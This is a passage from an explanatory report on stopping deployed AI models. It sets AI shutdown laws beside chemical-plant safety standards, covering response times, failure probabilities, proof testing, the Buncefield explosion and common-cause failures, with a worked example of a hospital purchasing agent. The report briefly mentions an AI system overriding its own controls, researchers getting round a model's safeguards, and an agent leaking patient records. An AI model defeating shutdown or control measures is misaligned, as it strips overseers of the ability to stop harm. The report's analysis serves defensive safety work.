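The numbers apply to reports, licences and corrective action by regulated companies. None of them limits how long a running model can take to stop after someone decides to stop it. Even in the AI Kill Switch Act, "as soon as practicable" applies only to preserving, notifying and confirming. The bill sets no deadline for the stop, though an individual order could presumably include one. None of the phrases in the table would settle whether Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 quickly enough in June.

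The texts are even vaguer about reliability. None states how often a shutdown may fail when needed, or how often anyone must test it. SB 1047 would have required outside audits of a developer's compliance, but the *Section-By-Section Summary* notes that it did not prescribe how to perform a shutdown, so auditors would have had no set standard to apply. The AI Kill Switch Act requires verification only after an emergency order, so the first thorough check of a company's shutdown could come during an actual emergency.

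The closest wording to an independence requirement is in an explanatory recital to the EU AI Act, which calls for built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". This covers an AI defeating its own controls, but it does not cover a single failure, such as the loss of a shared sign-in service, that disables both the product and the means of stopping it.

Two lesser-known texts are more exact. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal company policy from 2022, requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each would take to reach every endpoint, but it sets no maximum time. California's PAUSE Act, a 2026 bill on companion chatbots that did not pass, would have applied when a user expressed a credible crisis for a second time within 72 hours. The operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until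 a human moderator had reviewed the message and decided what to do. The bill could specify the trigger, the action and the condition for restarting partly because it dealt with one kind of product and one danger, whereas a general-purpose model may sit inside thousands of products.

### Where the missing numbers could come from

Legislators often leave technical detail to regulators, so numbers missing from a statute may still appear in the rules made under it. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary revisit the shutdown rule every year and, within 180 days of enactment, publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. The rule or the standards could set response times and test intervals, but the bill does not require either to do so, and only the rule would be binding.

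The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could produce standards sooner. Six companies signed these voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Accord recommends four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Perez found nothing in it about halting or suspending an AI system. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The standards could include a tested shutdown with a stated response time, but the Accord does not require one.

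The list of signatories also limits the Accord's reach over embedded models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it. Amazon and Microsoft did not, although many customers reach the signatories' models through their cloud platforms. Even under a strict standard for Anthropic's internal controls, Amazon would still control the Bedrock servers, and it has made no commitment under the Accord.

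## How does a chemical plant specify a shutdown?

Chemical plants routinely specify the response times, test intervals and failure rates that AI laws leave out. Their engineers work from two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) is the current edition of IEC 61511's main part. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003) reproduces the first edition, which already sets out the method.

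### A reactor that must not burst

In many chemical reactors, the reaction gives off heat and a pump circulates coolant to remove it. If the pump fails, the contents heat up, the reaction can run out of control, and rising pressure can burst the vessel. Ed Marszal, a member of the IEC 61511 committee, works through this case in a 2025 podcast from Kenexis, his safety consultancy.

A safety instrumented system guards against such an accident with a sensor, a logic solver and a final element. Here the sensor is a thermometer, the logic solver is a small computer that compares the temperature with a set limit, and the final element is a valve that injects a chemical to kill the reaction. Together they perform a shutdown function by detecting a dangerous condition, triggering a stop and bringing the process to a safe state, in which the hazard is no longer present. If any of the three fails,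 the function fails. AI laws and bills mostly address the ability to stop a model, which corresponds to the valve, and seldom address how to detect danger, which corresponds to the sensor.

The automatic shutdown is one of several layers of protection. The plant's ordinary control system keeps the temperature in its normal range, and an alarm prompts an operator to act if it drifts. If the automatic shutdown fails too, a relief valve can release the pressure, and barriers and evacuation plans limit the damage. Unless the ordinary control system meets the standard's requirements, engineers must assume that it cuts the risk by less than a factor of ten.

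Alarms help only if people interpret them correctly. Perez describes a 2014 accident at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, where operators blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar build-up of water in the pipes. The real cause was toxic methyl mercaptan, which escaped and killed four workers.

### What the specification must state

Engineers write a safety requirements specification, which sets out what the system has to do. The 2003 edition of the standard lists 27 items for the specification to cover, and the current edition lists 29. The table gives the main ones for the reactor. The values are invented, except for the ten-second response time, which is Kenexis's default.

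| Item | Example for the reactor |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | Loss of cooling bursts the vessel |
| Trigger | The temperature reaches 150°C |
| Safe state | The reaction has stopped and the temperature is falling |
| Response time | 10 seconds, against 60 seconds before the vessel could burst |
| Loss of power or signal | The valve moves to its safe position |
| Manual stop | A button works the valve without the logic solver |
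| Reset | The system stays shut down until an operator resets it |
| Bypass | Maintenance staff may disable the function for up to four hours, with a warning light on and an operator watching the temperature |
| Proof-test interval | One year |
| Required reliability | At most one failure in 100 demands |
| Spurious trips | At most one in five years |

A demand is an occasion when the plant needs the shutdown function. A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal faults that would otherwise stay hidden until a demand. A spurious trip is an unneeded shutdown.

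Unlike the EU AI Act, IEC 61511 requires a definition of the safe state, and a separate one for each shutdown function. The current edition also requires the state to be stable, as another Kenexis episode explains.

### Response time against time to harm

A shutdown's response time is hard to judge without knowing how much time was available. For Fable 5, nobody has published an estimate of how long the model could safely have kept running after the government's order.

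In the current edition of IEC 61511, the available time is called the process safety time, and it runs from the original failure to the accident that would follow if the shutdown function did nothing. Marszal considers it a poor guide because the shutdown function cannot use all of it. After the pump fails, the coolant keeps moving for a while, the contents warm slowly, and the metal sleeve around the thermometer must warm too. If the vessel would burst ten minutes after the pump failed, but the thermometer reading took nine minutes to reach its limit, the function would have only one minute to act. In January 2025 the committee was planning to base the requirement on this shorter period, under the name "maximum equipment response time".

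Kenexis normally divides its ten seconds into one for the sensor, one for the logic solver and eight for the valve, because large valves move at only about an inch per second. A 30-inch valve might need 30 seconds, which would be acceptable if the total of 32 still fitted within the time available. Marszal insists on a time for each component, since a valve supplier cannot do much with a time for the whole function. The same division matters even more for an embedded model, because the components often belong to different companies, and a cloud company has to know how many minutes of the total it has.

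### When silence means stop

In many plants, the shutdown valve needs electrical power to stay in its normal operating position. If the power fails or someone cuts the cable, a spring moves the valve to its safe position. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) describes this "de-energize-to-trip" approach at a particle accelerator laboratory. Perez notes that the approach is common practice, not a requirement of IEC 61511. The standard does require the specification to state whether the system trips when power is removed or when it is applied. Equipment that does not move to a safe state when it loses power must detect the loss and have a backup supply.

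Railways adopted a similar rule in the nineteenth century. A driver whose train set off a warning charge on the track had to stop and then treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Such defaults can also expose an attack. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They found it only because the controllers had entered a failed safe state and shut the plant down.

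In most proposals for stopping AI, by contrast, someone sends an order to stop, and the model keeps running if the order does not arrive. A short-lived access credential is closer to the plant's approach, because access ends unless someone renews it. This causes more spurious trips, since an ordinary network fault would also stop the product, which is why the specification sets a limit on them.

### How reliable must the function be?

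The required reliability follows from two estimates: how often demands occur, and how often people will tolerate the harm. Suppose the reactor loses its cooling once in ten years on average, and the company will accept a burst vessel at most once in a thousand years. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the shutdown function fails when it is needed. The calculation is:

- Frequency of harm = frequency of demands × PFD
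- 0.001 per year ≥ 0.1 per year × PFD
- PFD ≤ 0.01

The function must therefore work at least 99 times in 100. If a separate relief valve would save the vessel nine times in ten, the function would need a PFD of only 0.1. The standard bases the tolerable frequency on the current values of society, so engineers cannot work it out from the equipment.

The standards group these targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

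| Level | PFD, for occasional demands | Reduction in risk | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

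A PFD of exactly 0.01 falls at the strict end of SIL 1, and a PFD just below that is SIL 2, so specifying the number is safer than specifying the level alone. The process standard advises against relying on a single SIL 4 function and recommends considering a safer process or more layers of protection instead.

The PFD column applies when demands come no more than about once a year. The reactor's shutdown function fits this column because if it breaks, nothing happens until the cooling fails too. In continuous operation, a failure of the safety function creates the hazard by itself, as when a car's electronic steering fails on the road. Engineers then count dangerous failures per hour, and they normally do the same when demands come more than once a year. By this measure, the lenient end of SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure in about 11 years. The classifier that now guards Fable 5 screens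 every request, so an hourly rate would suit it better than a PFD.

### A specification for the purchasing agent

The same items can describe a shutdown for the hospital purchasing agent. The values below are invented and cover only one hazard, the oversized order.

| Item | Illustrative value | Who must provide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | The agent sends a supplier an order far larger than the hospital can use or store | Hospital and product maker |
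| Trigger | An order in the queue is more than three times the usual size for that item, or a storekeeper presses "hold" | Hospital for the usual sizes; product maker for the check and the button |
| Safe state | No order leaves the queue without a named employee's approval, and staff can order urgent items by telephone | Product maker for the queue; hospital for the staff |
| Response time | 2 minutes, against at least 10 minutes before an order goes out | Product maker |
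| Loss of power or signal | The queue sends nothing unless the checking program has renewed its permission within the past minute | Product maker |
| Manual stop | The "hold" button works even if the checking program has crashed | Product maker |
| Reset | A purchasing manager reviews every order in the queue before releasing it | Hospital |
| Bypass | A manager may exempt one order for up to an hour, and the system logs the exemption | Hospital and product maker |
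| Proof-test interval | Three months | Hospital and product maker |
| Required reliability | PFD of at most 0.04 | Hospital for the target; product maker for meeting it |
| Spurious trips | At most one a month | Hospital |

Suppose the order for 4,800 bags of saline entered the queue at 5:20. The process safety time would be 40 minutes, because the queue empties at 6:00. The storekeeper noticed the error at 5:50, with ten minutes left. An automatic size check could have caught it within a minute of the order's arrival. But an order entering at 5:59 would leave almost no time, so the specification works only if the product maker holds every order for at least ten minutes. A software company can often add such a delay, but the operator of a hot reactor has much less freedom to do so.

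The PFD is based on the assumptions that the agent produces an oversized order once every two years and that the hospital will accept one getting through every fifty years. Dividing the accepted rate of 0.02 a year by the expected rate of 0.5 a year gives 0.04, which is in SIL 1, the least demanding band. But if the product maker has 200 such customers, their agents will produce about 100 oversized orders a year, and about four will get through. If one shared program guards all 200 queues, it will face far more than one demand a year, and engineers would assess it by its dangerous failures per hour instead of its PFD.

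The table omits the model's developer and the cloud company because holding the queue is enough for this hazard. An agent that leaked patient records by email would need a specification with a different trigger and shutdown point.

### How far does the comparison hold?

A plant's operator usually controls the sensor, the logic solver and the valve, but IEC 61511 does not depend on this. It leaves the division of work among designers, suppliers, owners and contractors to safety planning and national rules, but requires someone to identify every responsible organisation and inform it of its duties. No one clearly has that job in the chain of organisations behind an embedded model. For the purchasing agent, the product maker is the natural candidate, but it would need commitments from the hospital and, for some hazards, from the cloud company and the developer.

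The larger difference is how well people know the hazards. Plant engineers can list the ways a particular reactor might burst, but nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might fail. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that such models have too many applications for anyone to assess their risks in general. She proposes defining the conditions in which a system is meant to work, as makers of self-driving cars do, and assessing each use separately. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

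Khlaaf's argument favours writing a specification for the purchasing agent rather than for the model inside it. But a shutdown function responds only to triggers that someone has thought of. Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards after the model's release, and no earlier specification could have named that technique as a trigger. A manual stop helps with unforeseen hazards if someone notices them.

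A stopped reactor can usually stay stopped, whereas Perez argues that a clean stop for an AI agent must also close each task the agent has left behind. But according to the standard, some processes are safe only while someone continues to control them. Engineers should also look for states that are safe individually but dangerous together, such as several vessels releasing gas into one flare at once. Similarly, if 200 hospitals held their queues and telephoned the same supplier on the same afternoon, each would be following its specification, but the supplier might be unable to cope.

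The demand rate is probably the least reliable number in the purchasing agent's specification. Engineers can measure how fast parts of a plant wear out, but Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic, meaning that they follow from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. One faulty model update could produce oversized orders at all 200 hospitals in a day. A demand rate of one every two years would then be badly misleading, even if it matched the average over a decade.

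### Does AI need a SIL?

The answer depends on whether the SIL would apply to the AI or to the mechanism that stops it. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the AI itself may need one. Engineers set a SIL by the consequences of failure and treat the control system as a black box, so it makes no difference whether the system uses AI. On this view, a nursing robot would need a SIL, but an assistance system normally would not if a human could always override it.

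IEC 61508 lists AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, treat this as a ban in practice and link it to doubts about whether engineers can understand, predict and test an AI's behaviour. Braband and Schäbe read the entry more narrowly, as covering AI that corrects faults in a running control system. The wording supports this reading, since the entry pairs AI with fault correction. But Sovrano and Masetti's doubts apply to AI in any safety role.

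Even if an AI should have a SIL, it is hard to show that it meets one. Braband and Schäbe estimate that demonstrating SIL 1 would take three million hours of operation without a failure, or about 340 years on one machine. Carrone explains that testing cannot establish ordinary software's failure rate with confidence either, so a SIL determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software. Khlaaf doubts that this approach works for AI, because a model's designers decide how it learns but not what it learns.

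AI models' error rates are also far above what a SIL allows. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, found that the best image classifiers of the time failed more than once in a hundred uses. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, gives 80–99% as the typical target accuracy for AI models. Lohn's classifiers are long out of date, and accuracy per decision is not the same measure as failures per hour. Still, an agent that placed 100 orders a day would have to make no more than one dangerous error in about 400,000 orders to reach SIL 1 for continuous operation.

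A SIL is much easier to assign to the mechanism that stops the AI than to the AI itself. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies the second approach to cars. A separate monitor, which engineers can verify, detects when the AI fails without warning and triggers the safe state. Lohn notes that a SIL applies to a whole function, so a reliable system can contain less reliable parts. For the purchasing agent, the size check and the queue would have to meet SIL 1, and both could be ordinary software. The model would not need a SIL for this hazard.

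This works because an oversized order is easy to recognise. An order for the right number of bags of the wrong solution would pass the size check, and a pharmacist, or perhaps a second AI model, would have to catch it. Either would be the sensor, and IEC 61511 requires engineers to account for the reliability of any person who is part of a safety instrumented system. If a pharmacist missed one wrong order in ten, the PFD would be at least 0.1, two and a half times the limit of 0.04, even if the queue never failed.

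## How can anyone know the shutdown will work?

The specification for the hospital's purchasing agent requires its shutdown function to have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at most 0.04. Checking that the function meets this limit is much harder than setting the limit, because the function is idle almost all the time, and a broken one looks the same as a working one until it is needed.

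### Faults that stay hidden

Some faults are obvious at once. If the program that checks order sizes crashes and the queue stops, staff notice within minutes, and the only harm is an unnecessary stoppage. But if the product maker renames a field in its order form, the program might read every quantity as zero. Orders of any size would then go through, and nobody would learn that the check had failed until a storekeeper found an oversized delivery, such as 4,800 bags of saline.

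The chance that such a fault is present grows with the time since anyone last looked for it. The PFD therefore rises until a test reveals the fault and someone repairs it, according to *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The average PFD can be calculated from the rate at which hidden dangerous faults arise, λ (lambda), and the time between tests, T, if λ is constant, each test finds every fault, and repairs are immediate.

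- Just after a test, the PFD is zero.
- At a time t after the test, the chance that a fault has arisen is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.
- Just before the next test, the PFD has therefore reached about λT.
- The rise is almost a straight line, so the average PFD is about λT/2.

A fault is equally likely to arise at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Brissaud and Lanternier (2009), in *Les probabilités de défaillance comme indicateurs de performance des barrières techniques*, derive the same result for a function with a single channel and no duplicate to take over.

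If a shutdown mechanism develops an average of 0.05 hidden faults a year, or one every twenty years (an invented rate), and is tested completely every month, its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.05 × 1/12 ÷ 2, or about 0.002. With a yearly test, it would be 0.025.

The formula does not include how often demands occur. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the average PFD is the fraction of time the function is out of action. A function that is broken 2% of the time will fail on 2% of demands if demands come at random moments. A faulty software update could violate that condition by producing an oversized order and disabling the size check on the same day.

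### Tests that miss faults

Real tests seldom find every fault. According to HSE, this is because testing some components would destroy them, testing others would interrupt production or endanger workers, and some test methods are inadequate. Brissaud and Lanternier add that companies often replace a physical test with a cheaper electronic simulation. In their view, only a test in a real situation could be considered complete, and for many hazards, such as a toxic gas leak, that would cause more danger than it prevented. Embedded models present the same difficulty, because a complete shutdown test would cut off real hospitals.

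Test coverage, c, is the share of hidden dangerous faults that a test would reveal. If the remaining faults come to light only every L years, at a major overhaul for example, the formula gains a second term:

- PFD ≈ c × λT/2 + (1 − c) × λL/2

The table keeps the rate of 0.05 faults a year and assumes that whatever the test misses surfaces every five years.

| Time between tests | Faults the test reveals | Average PFD |
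| --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 100% | 0.002 |
| One month | 70% | 0.039 |
| One week | 70% | 0.038 |
| Three months | 70% | 0.042 |
| One month | 95% | 0.008 |

Missing 30% of the faults makes the probability of failure on demand (PFD) almost nineteen times as high. Testing every week instead of every month hardly helps, because the extra tests miss the same faults. At the three-month interval in the purchasing agent's specification, the PFD would be just over the limit of 0.04.

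A coverage of 70% is realistic for some equipment. Valve Magazine (2017) gives about that figure for a test that only confirms a valve can move through its full range. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* describes a valve that the operator can test fully only every four years, when the plant shuts down. With that test alone, its PFD is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months reduces the PFD to 0.015, but even an hourly partial test could not bring it below 0.014.

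More elaborate mathematics would not change the result much. Brissaud and Oliveira (2012), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, applied four methods, from approximate equations to computer simulation, to the same cases and got very similar results. The difficulty is knowing the fault rate and the coverage, and nobody appears to have published either for an AI shutdown.

A developer that tests only its own switch has a coverage problem of this kind. Suppose 70% of the hidden faults are in the developer's systems and 30% are in the products built on its model. Every month the developer withdraws the model from a test account and confirms that requests fail. These tests would not reveal that one product switches to a second route to the model, or that another still empties its queue at six o'clock. The developer could truthfully report a PFD of about 0.0015 for its own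 part, while the whole chain failed about 27 times as often.

The missed faults may also take longer than five years to surface. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, note that they can stay hidden for a system's whole life unless a demand or a complete overhaul exposes them. Tests are supposed to find faults before a real demand does, and the rule of thumb in HSE's example is that the demand rate multiplied by the longest test interval should be far below one. The purchasing agent produces an oversized order about once every two years. With five years between complete tests, the product is 2.5, so a real oversized order would usually expose the fault before a test did.

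### Buncefield: a test that could disable the switch

On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The fire burned for five days. The tank had a separate shutdown switch to prevent such an overflow, but it did not work.

*Buncefield* is the official account, published by the COMAH Competent Authority, the two British regulators responsible for major industrial hazards. The gauge that measured the petrol in the tank had been sticking for months, and at 3:05 that morning it stuck again. The control room's screen and alarms both relied on that gauge, so no alarm sounded as the tank filled. An independent high-level switch should then have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. Petrol began to spill at 5:37, and the explosion followed shortly after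 six.

The switch had a test lever with three positions. Raising the lever imitated a full tank and set off the alarm. The horizontal position was for normal operation. Lowering the lever disabled the switch, and this position existed only because the same design could also detect a low tank level. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. Without one, the lever could drop or a technician could leave it down, so someone could record a successful test and leave the switch disabled.

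The regulators established what each company understood about this arrangement.

| Company | What it knew | Where it fell short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TAV Engineering, the supplier | It had designed the switch to need a padlock, and it knew that customers used its switches at hazardous sites | It did not tell the others that the padlock was critical, or ask how they would use the switch |
| Motherwell Control Systems, the installer and maintenance contractor | Its staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering | It did not obtain the necessary information from TAV, and it installed the switch without the padlock |
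| Hertfordshire Oil Storage, the site operator | Its staff did not know that the padlock had to go back on after a test | It did not properly oversee the ordering, installation and testing of the switch |

The people who tested and relied on the switch lacked crucial information that the supplier had. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, operating staff said the switch did not work, even though maintenance tests showed that it did. The site's auditors had checked that safety systems were in place, but not whether they were effective or used.

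The control room also had a red emergency stop button on its screen, which was supposed to close the tank's valves, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and Motherwell never tested it. The supervisors had no direct control over two of the three incoming pipelines. To stop those in an emergency, they had to telephone another terminal, rely on the high-level switch or use an alarm point on a neighbouring company's site. A developer that has to ask AWS to withdraw its model from Bedrock similarly lacks direct control over the shutdown.

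TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal. The pin is better than a reminder about the padlock because nobody has to remember anything. A software test can create a similar risk. An engineer might exempt a hospital's agent from the size check to test another part of the product, then forget to restore the check. Like TAV's pin, an exemption that expires automatically after an hour wouldn't rely on anyone's memory.

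### One shutdown, many products

A popular model may be inside hundreds of products, and a shutdown that works well for each can still fail somewhere almost every time. Suppose 500 products use a model, and each has a 1% chance of not stopping when the developer orders a shutdown. One might find another copy of the model on a different cloud platform, while another might go on sending orders that are already in its queue. If the failures are independent:

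- Expected number of products that keep running = 500 × 0.01 = 5
- Chance that all 500 stop = 0.99^500 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

In about 98% of shutdowns, between one and ten products would keep running. A 99% chance of stopping all 500 would require each product to have a PFD of about 0.00002, which is in SIL 4, the strictest band. Products that share software would tend to fail together, so in practice many shutdowns might stop every product and a few might leave many running, with the average still five per shutdown.

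Developers would therefore almost always fail a rule that every product must stop, even if every product maker did its work well. Counting the failures is not much better, because products differ so much in size. Suppose ten large products send 80% of the requests to the model, and the other 490 send the rest. Five small products that kept running would account for about 0.2% of requests, but a single large one would account for 8%.

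A better measure is the share of traffic stopped by a given time. A developer might commit to stopping 99% of requests within ten minutes and 99.9% within an hour, compared with the traffic just before the order. Companies that charge by usage presumably already count requests. In June, Simon Willison's script showed that one user still had Fable 5 more than an hour after Anthropic announced the model's suspension. A graph of requests answered per minute would have shown whether a few users or millions still had access.

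The measure cannot include copies whose traffic nobody reports. It also counts a request for a poem the same as a request from an agent that controls a water pump, so the most dangerous products would need their own figures. And because it covers only the model, it would miss an order already in a queue. For the purchasing agent, the corresponding measure would be the share of queues that had stopped sending unapproved orders.

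### How many successful tests are enough?

Engineers can estimate how likely a valve is to fail when it is needed from the failure records of thousands of similar valves. Without comparable records for AI shutdowns, a developer would have to rely mainly on its own tests and would need to run many of them.

A developer that passes 299 independent tests without a failure can say, with 95% confidence, that the shutdown's PFD is below 0.01. If the true PFD were 0.01, the chance of passing n tests in a row would be 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at 299 tests. If one test fails, the developer needs 473 tests in total to support the same claim.

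| PFD that the tests support, at 95% confidence | Tests needed, with no failures | Time needed at one test a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.1 | 29 | About 2.5 years |
| Below 0.04 | 74 | About 6 years |
| Below 0.01 | 299 | About 25 years |
| Below 0.001 | 2,995 | About 250 years |

By the same calculation, a single success supports only the claim that the PFD is below 0.95. The June withdrawal provides roughly that much evidence, and only if it counts as a success, which assumes a deadline that nobody has published.

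A developer could run 299 software tests in an afternoon. But if it repeats the same test on the same program under the same conditions, it will probably get the same result each time, and the later tests will add almost no evidence. The calculation requires tests that are as varied as real demands. Some should come at busy hours, some while agents are halfway through long tasks, and some while a cloud platform is already having trouble.

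A shutdown is easier to test when the model is in a large number of products. If a developer picked 299 products at random from a much larger number, ordered a shutdown and saw all of them stop, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its products would have failed to stop that day. It would know less about the following month, after the product makers had changed their software.

### Faults that come from changes

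The formulas for probability of failure on demand (PFD) were made for parts that wear out. Brissaud and Oliveira note that IEC 61508 requires the calculation for random hardware failures. Software failures are systematic, so a size check with a bug will fail every time the conditions for that bug occur.

The formula can still serve as a rough guide if λ stands for the rate of harmful changes. Suppose a product maker changes its software 100 times a year, and one change in 2,000 silently breaks the shutdown. That gives the 0.05 hidden faults a year in the earlier example. It also suggests testing after every change. An automatic test could then find a fault within minutes, whereas a fault introduced the day after a monthly test would stay hidden for about four weeks. Changes at other companies are harder to catch because the product maker may not hear about them. For example, the cloud company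 may alter how it applies access rules, or the hospital may install a new stock system.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, shows how software can fail even when no one has changed it. Carrone recounts that engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, a rocket with different requirements. Shortly after launch, the software produced a number too large for the format meant to hold it. The backup guidance computer shut down, and the identical main computer did the same a moment later. About 39 seconds into the flight, the rocket broke up and exploded.

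Safety engineers cannot measure such faults the way they measure corrosion, so they look for other grounds for confidence. IEC 61508 grades a component's "systematic capability", which reflects how well its makers guarded against design faults. A higher grade requires stricter methods of specification, review and testing. For the purchasing agent, this favours a size check of a few dozen lines of code that two people can read in full over a complex one that nobody fully understands.

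Engineers also rely on evidence from prior use, a record of the same device working in similar conditions. The Ariane 5 failure shows that conditions can seem similar yet differ in ways that matter. The June withdrawal is useful evidence that Anthropic can cut off a model on its own services, but weak evidence about agents in the middle of long tasks, because no public log records what happened to them.

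Drills can supply some of the missing evidence, and a company can run them in stages to limit the harm. The product maker might first stop a test copy of the purchasing agent, then one hospital's agent on a quiet Sunday, then the agents in one region, and finally all of them for a few minutes. Each stage adds conditions the previous one lacked, such as real suppliers and real staff on the phones. The Ariane investigators similarly recommended testing a rocket's complete system with realistic data and as much real equipment as possible.

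### Has any AI developer run a shutdown drill?

Large internet companies have run drills on live systems for years. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to fix any problems. Google regularly has staff practise responding to staged disasters, such as the loss of a data centre.

Netflix's drills test almost the opposite of a shutdown. They succeed if other servers take over and viewers notice nothing. A product maker that practises the same way will make its product harder to stop on purpose. In a shutdown drill, a product that switched to a backup copy of the withdrawn model would fail.

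The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers which emergency measures they had. One option was a tested ability to return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. Another was at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the past year. xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI both ticked the first option but not the second.

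OpenAI, answering in its own words, described an ability to roll models back quickly and gave an example from that year, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. It did not mention a drill, although OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an early version of its safety policy, had assigned one of its teams to manage safety drills. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, quotes the same answer about the rollback. The summary of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Zhipu, now called Z.ai, with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" but does not mention a drill either.

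So none of the three companies in the July 2025 survey reported a shutdown drill. A rollback is different because the products keep running on an older model, and their makers may not need to do anything. Even a company that reported a live drill would not have shown that it could stop an embedded model, because the question covered any kind of emergency and did not mention other companies' products.

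The answers also leave out what an outsider would need to calculate a PFD. In Britain, under HSE's *Discipline guidance*, the safety report for a hazardous site should state how often the operator tests its safety systems and how it chose that interval. Zhipu and xAI reported a successful rollback test within the previous 12 months, but did not say how many tests they had run, how long the rollback took or whether the test included any customer's product.

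## What must the shutdown be independent of?

A company usually tests its shutdown on an ordinary day, when staff can sign in, the network works and the monitoring screens are accurate. The event that makes a shutdown necessary may also disrupt some of these. Process engineers therefore examine what a shutdown function shares with the equipment it protects and with any backup safeguards.

### Why plants separate shutdown from control

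Suppose a chemical reactor's ordinary control system and its automatic shutdown both relied on one thermometer. If the thermometer stuck at a normal reading, that single fault would let the reactor overheat and keep the shutdown from responding. At Buncefield, the control room's screen and its first alarms failed together because both relied on the same sticking gauge. IEC 61511 forbids sharing a device like this unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

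Maintenance is another reason for separation. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group, notes that engineers change a plant's control system far more often than its safety system. If the two are separate, a routine change to one is unlikely to break the other, and engineers have less to re-examine each time. The maker of the hospital's purchasing agent may likewise update it 100 times a year, while the check on order sizes hardly changes. If the check is part of the same program, any of those updates could disable it.

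Plants separate the two systems to different degrees. Older plants typically gave each system its own controller, network and engineering workstation, often from different suppliers. In newer plants, the two systems may share a network, a workstation or even the controller. The Association does not rule out these designs, but warns that the same team may build, change and maintain both systems. It recommends separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate engineers.

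### Two switches with a fault in common

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly separate safeguards. Suppose an agent starts emailing patient records to strangers. The developer could withdraw the model, or the product maker could stop the program that runs the agent. Either would prevent further emails, as long as the product has no other model to switch to.

Suppose also that each switch develops 0.05 hidden faults a year (λ), and that a complete test checks both on the same day every month, so the interval T is one-twelfth of a year. A single switch then has an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of λT/2, or about 0.002. With two switches, the agent keeps running only if both are broken:

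- At a time t after the test, the chance that a particular switch is broken is about λt.
- If faults arise independently, the chance that both are broken is about (λt)².
- Averaged over the interval, this is (λT)²/3, or about 0.0000058.

Squaring 0.002 would give too low a figure, because both switches are most likely to be broken at the same time, just before a test.

The beta factor, β, is the share of faults that strike both switches. It divides the fault rate into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. The shared part behaves like a fault in a single switch, so:

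- PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With a beta factor of 10%, the first term is about 0.000005 and the second about 0.000208. The total is 0.000213, about 37 times the total under full independence, and shared faults account for about 98% of it.

| Share of faults that strike both switches (β) | Average PFD | Compared with full independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.0000058 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.000027 | 4.6 times worse |
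| 5% | 0.00011 | 19 times worse |
| 10% | 0.00021 | 37 times worse |
| 20% | 0.00042 | 73 times worse |
| 100% | 0.0021 | 360 times worse |

A third switch would hardly help if the shared faults affected it too. When a tenth of the faults are shared, extra switches cannot reduce the PFD below about a tenth of a single switch's. The gain can be even smaller, as in one case Brissaud and Oliveira calculated, where 10% of hidden faults were shared and tests missed many faults. There, a second channel reduced the PFD only from about 0.12 to 0.028.

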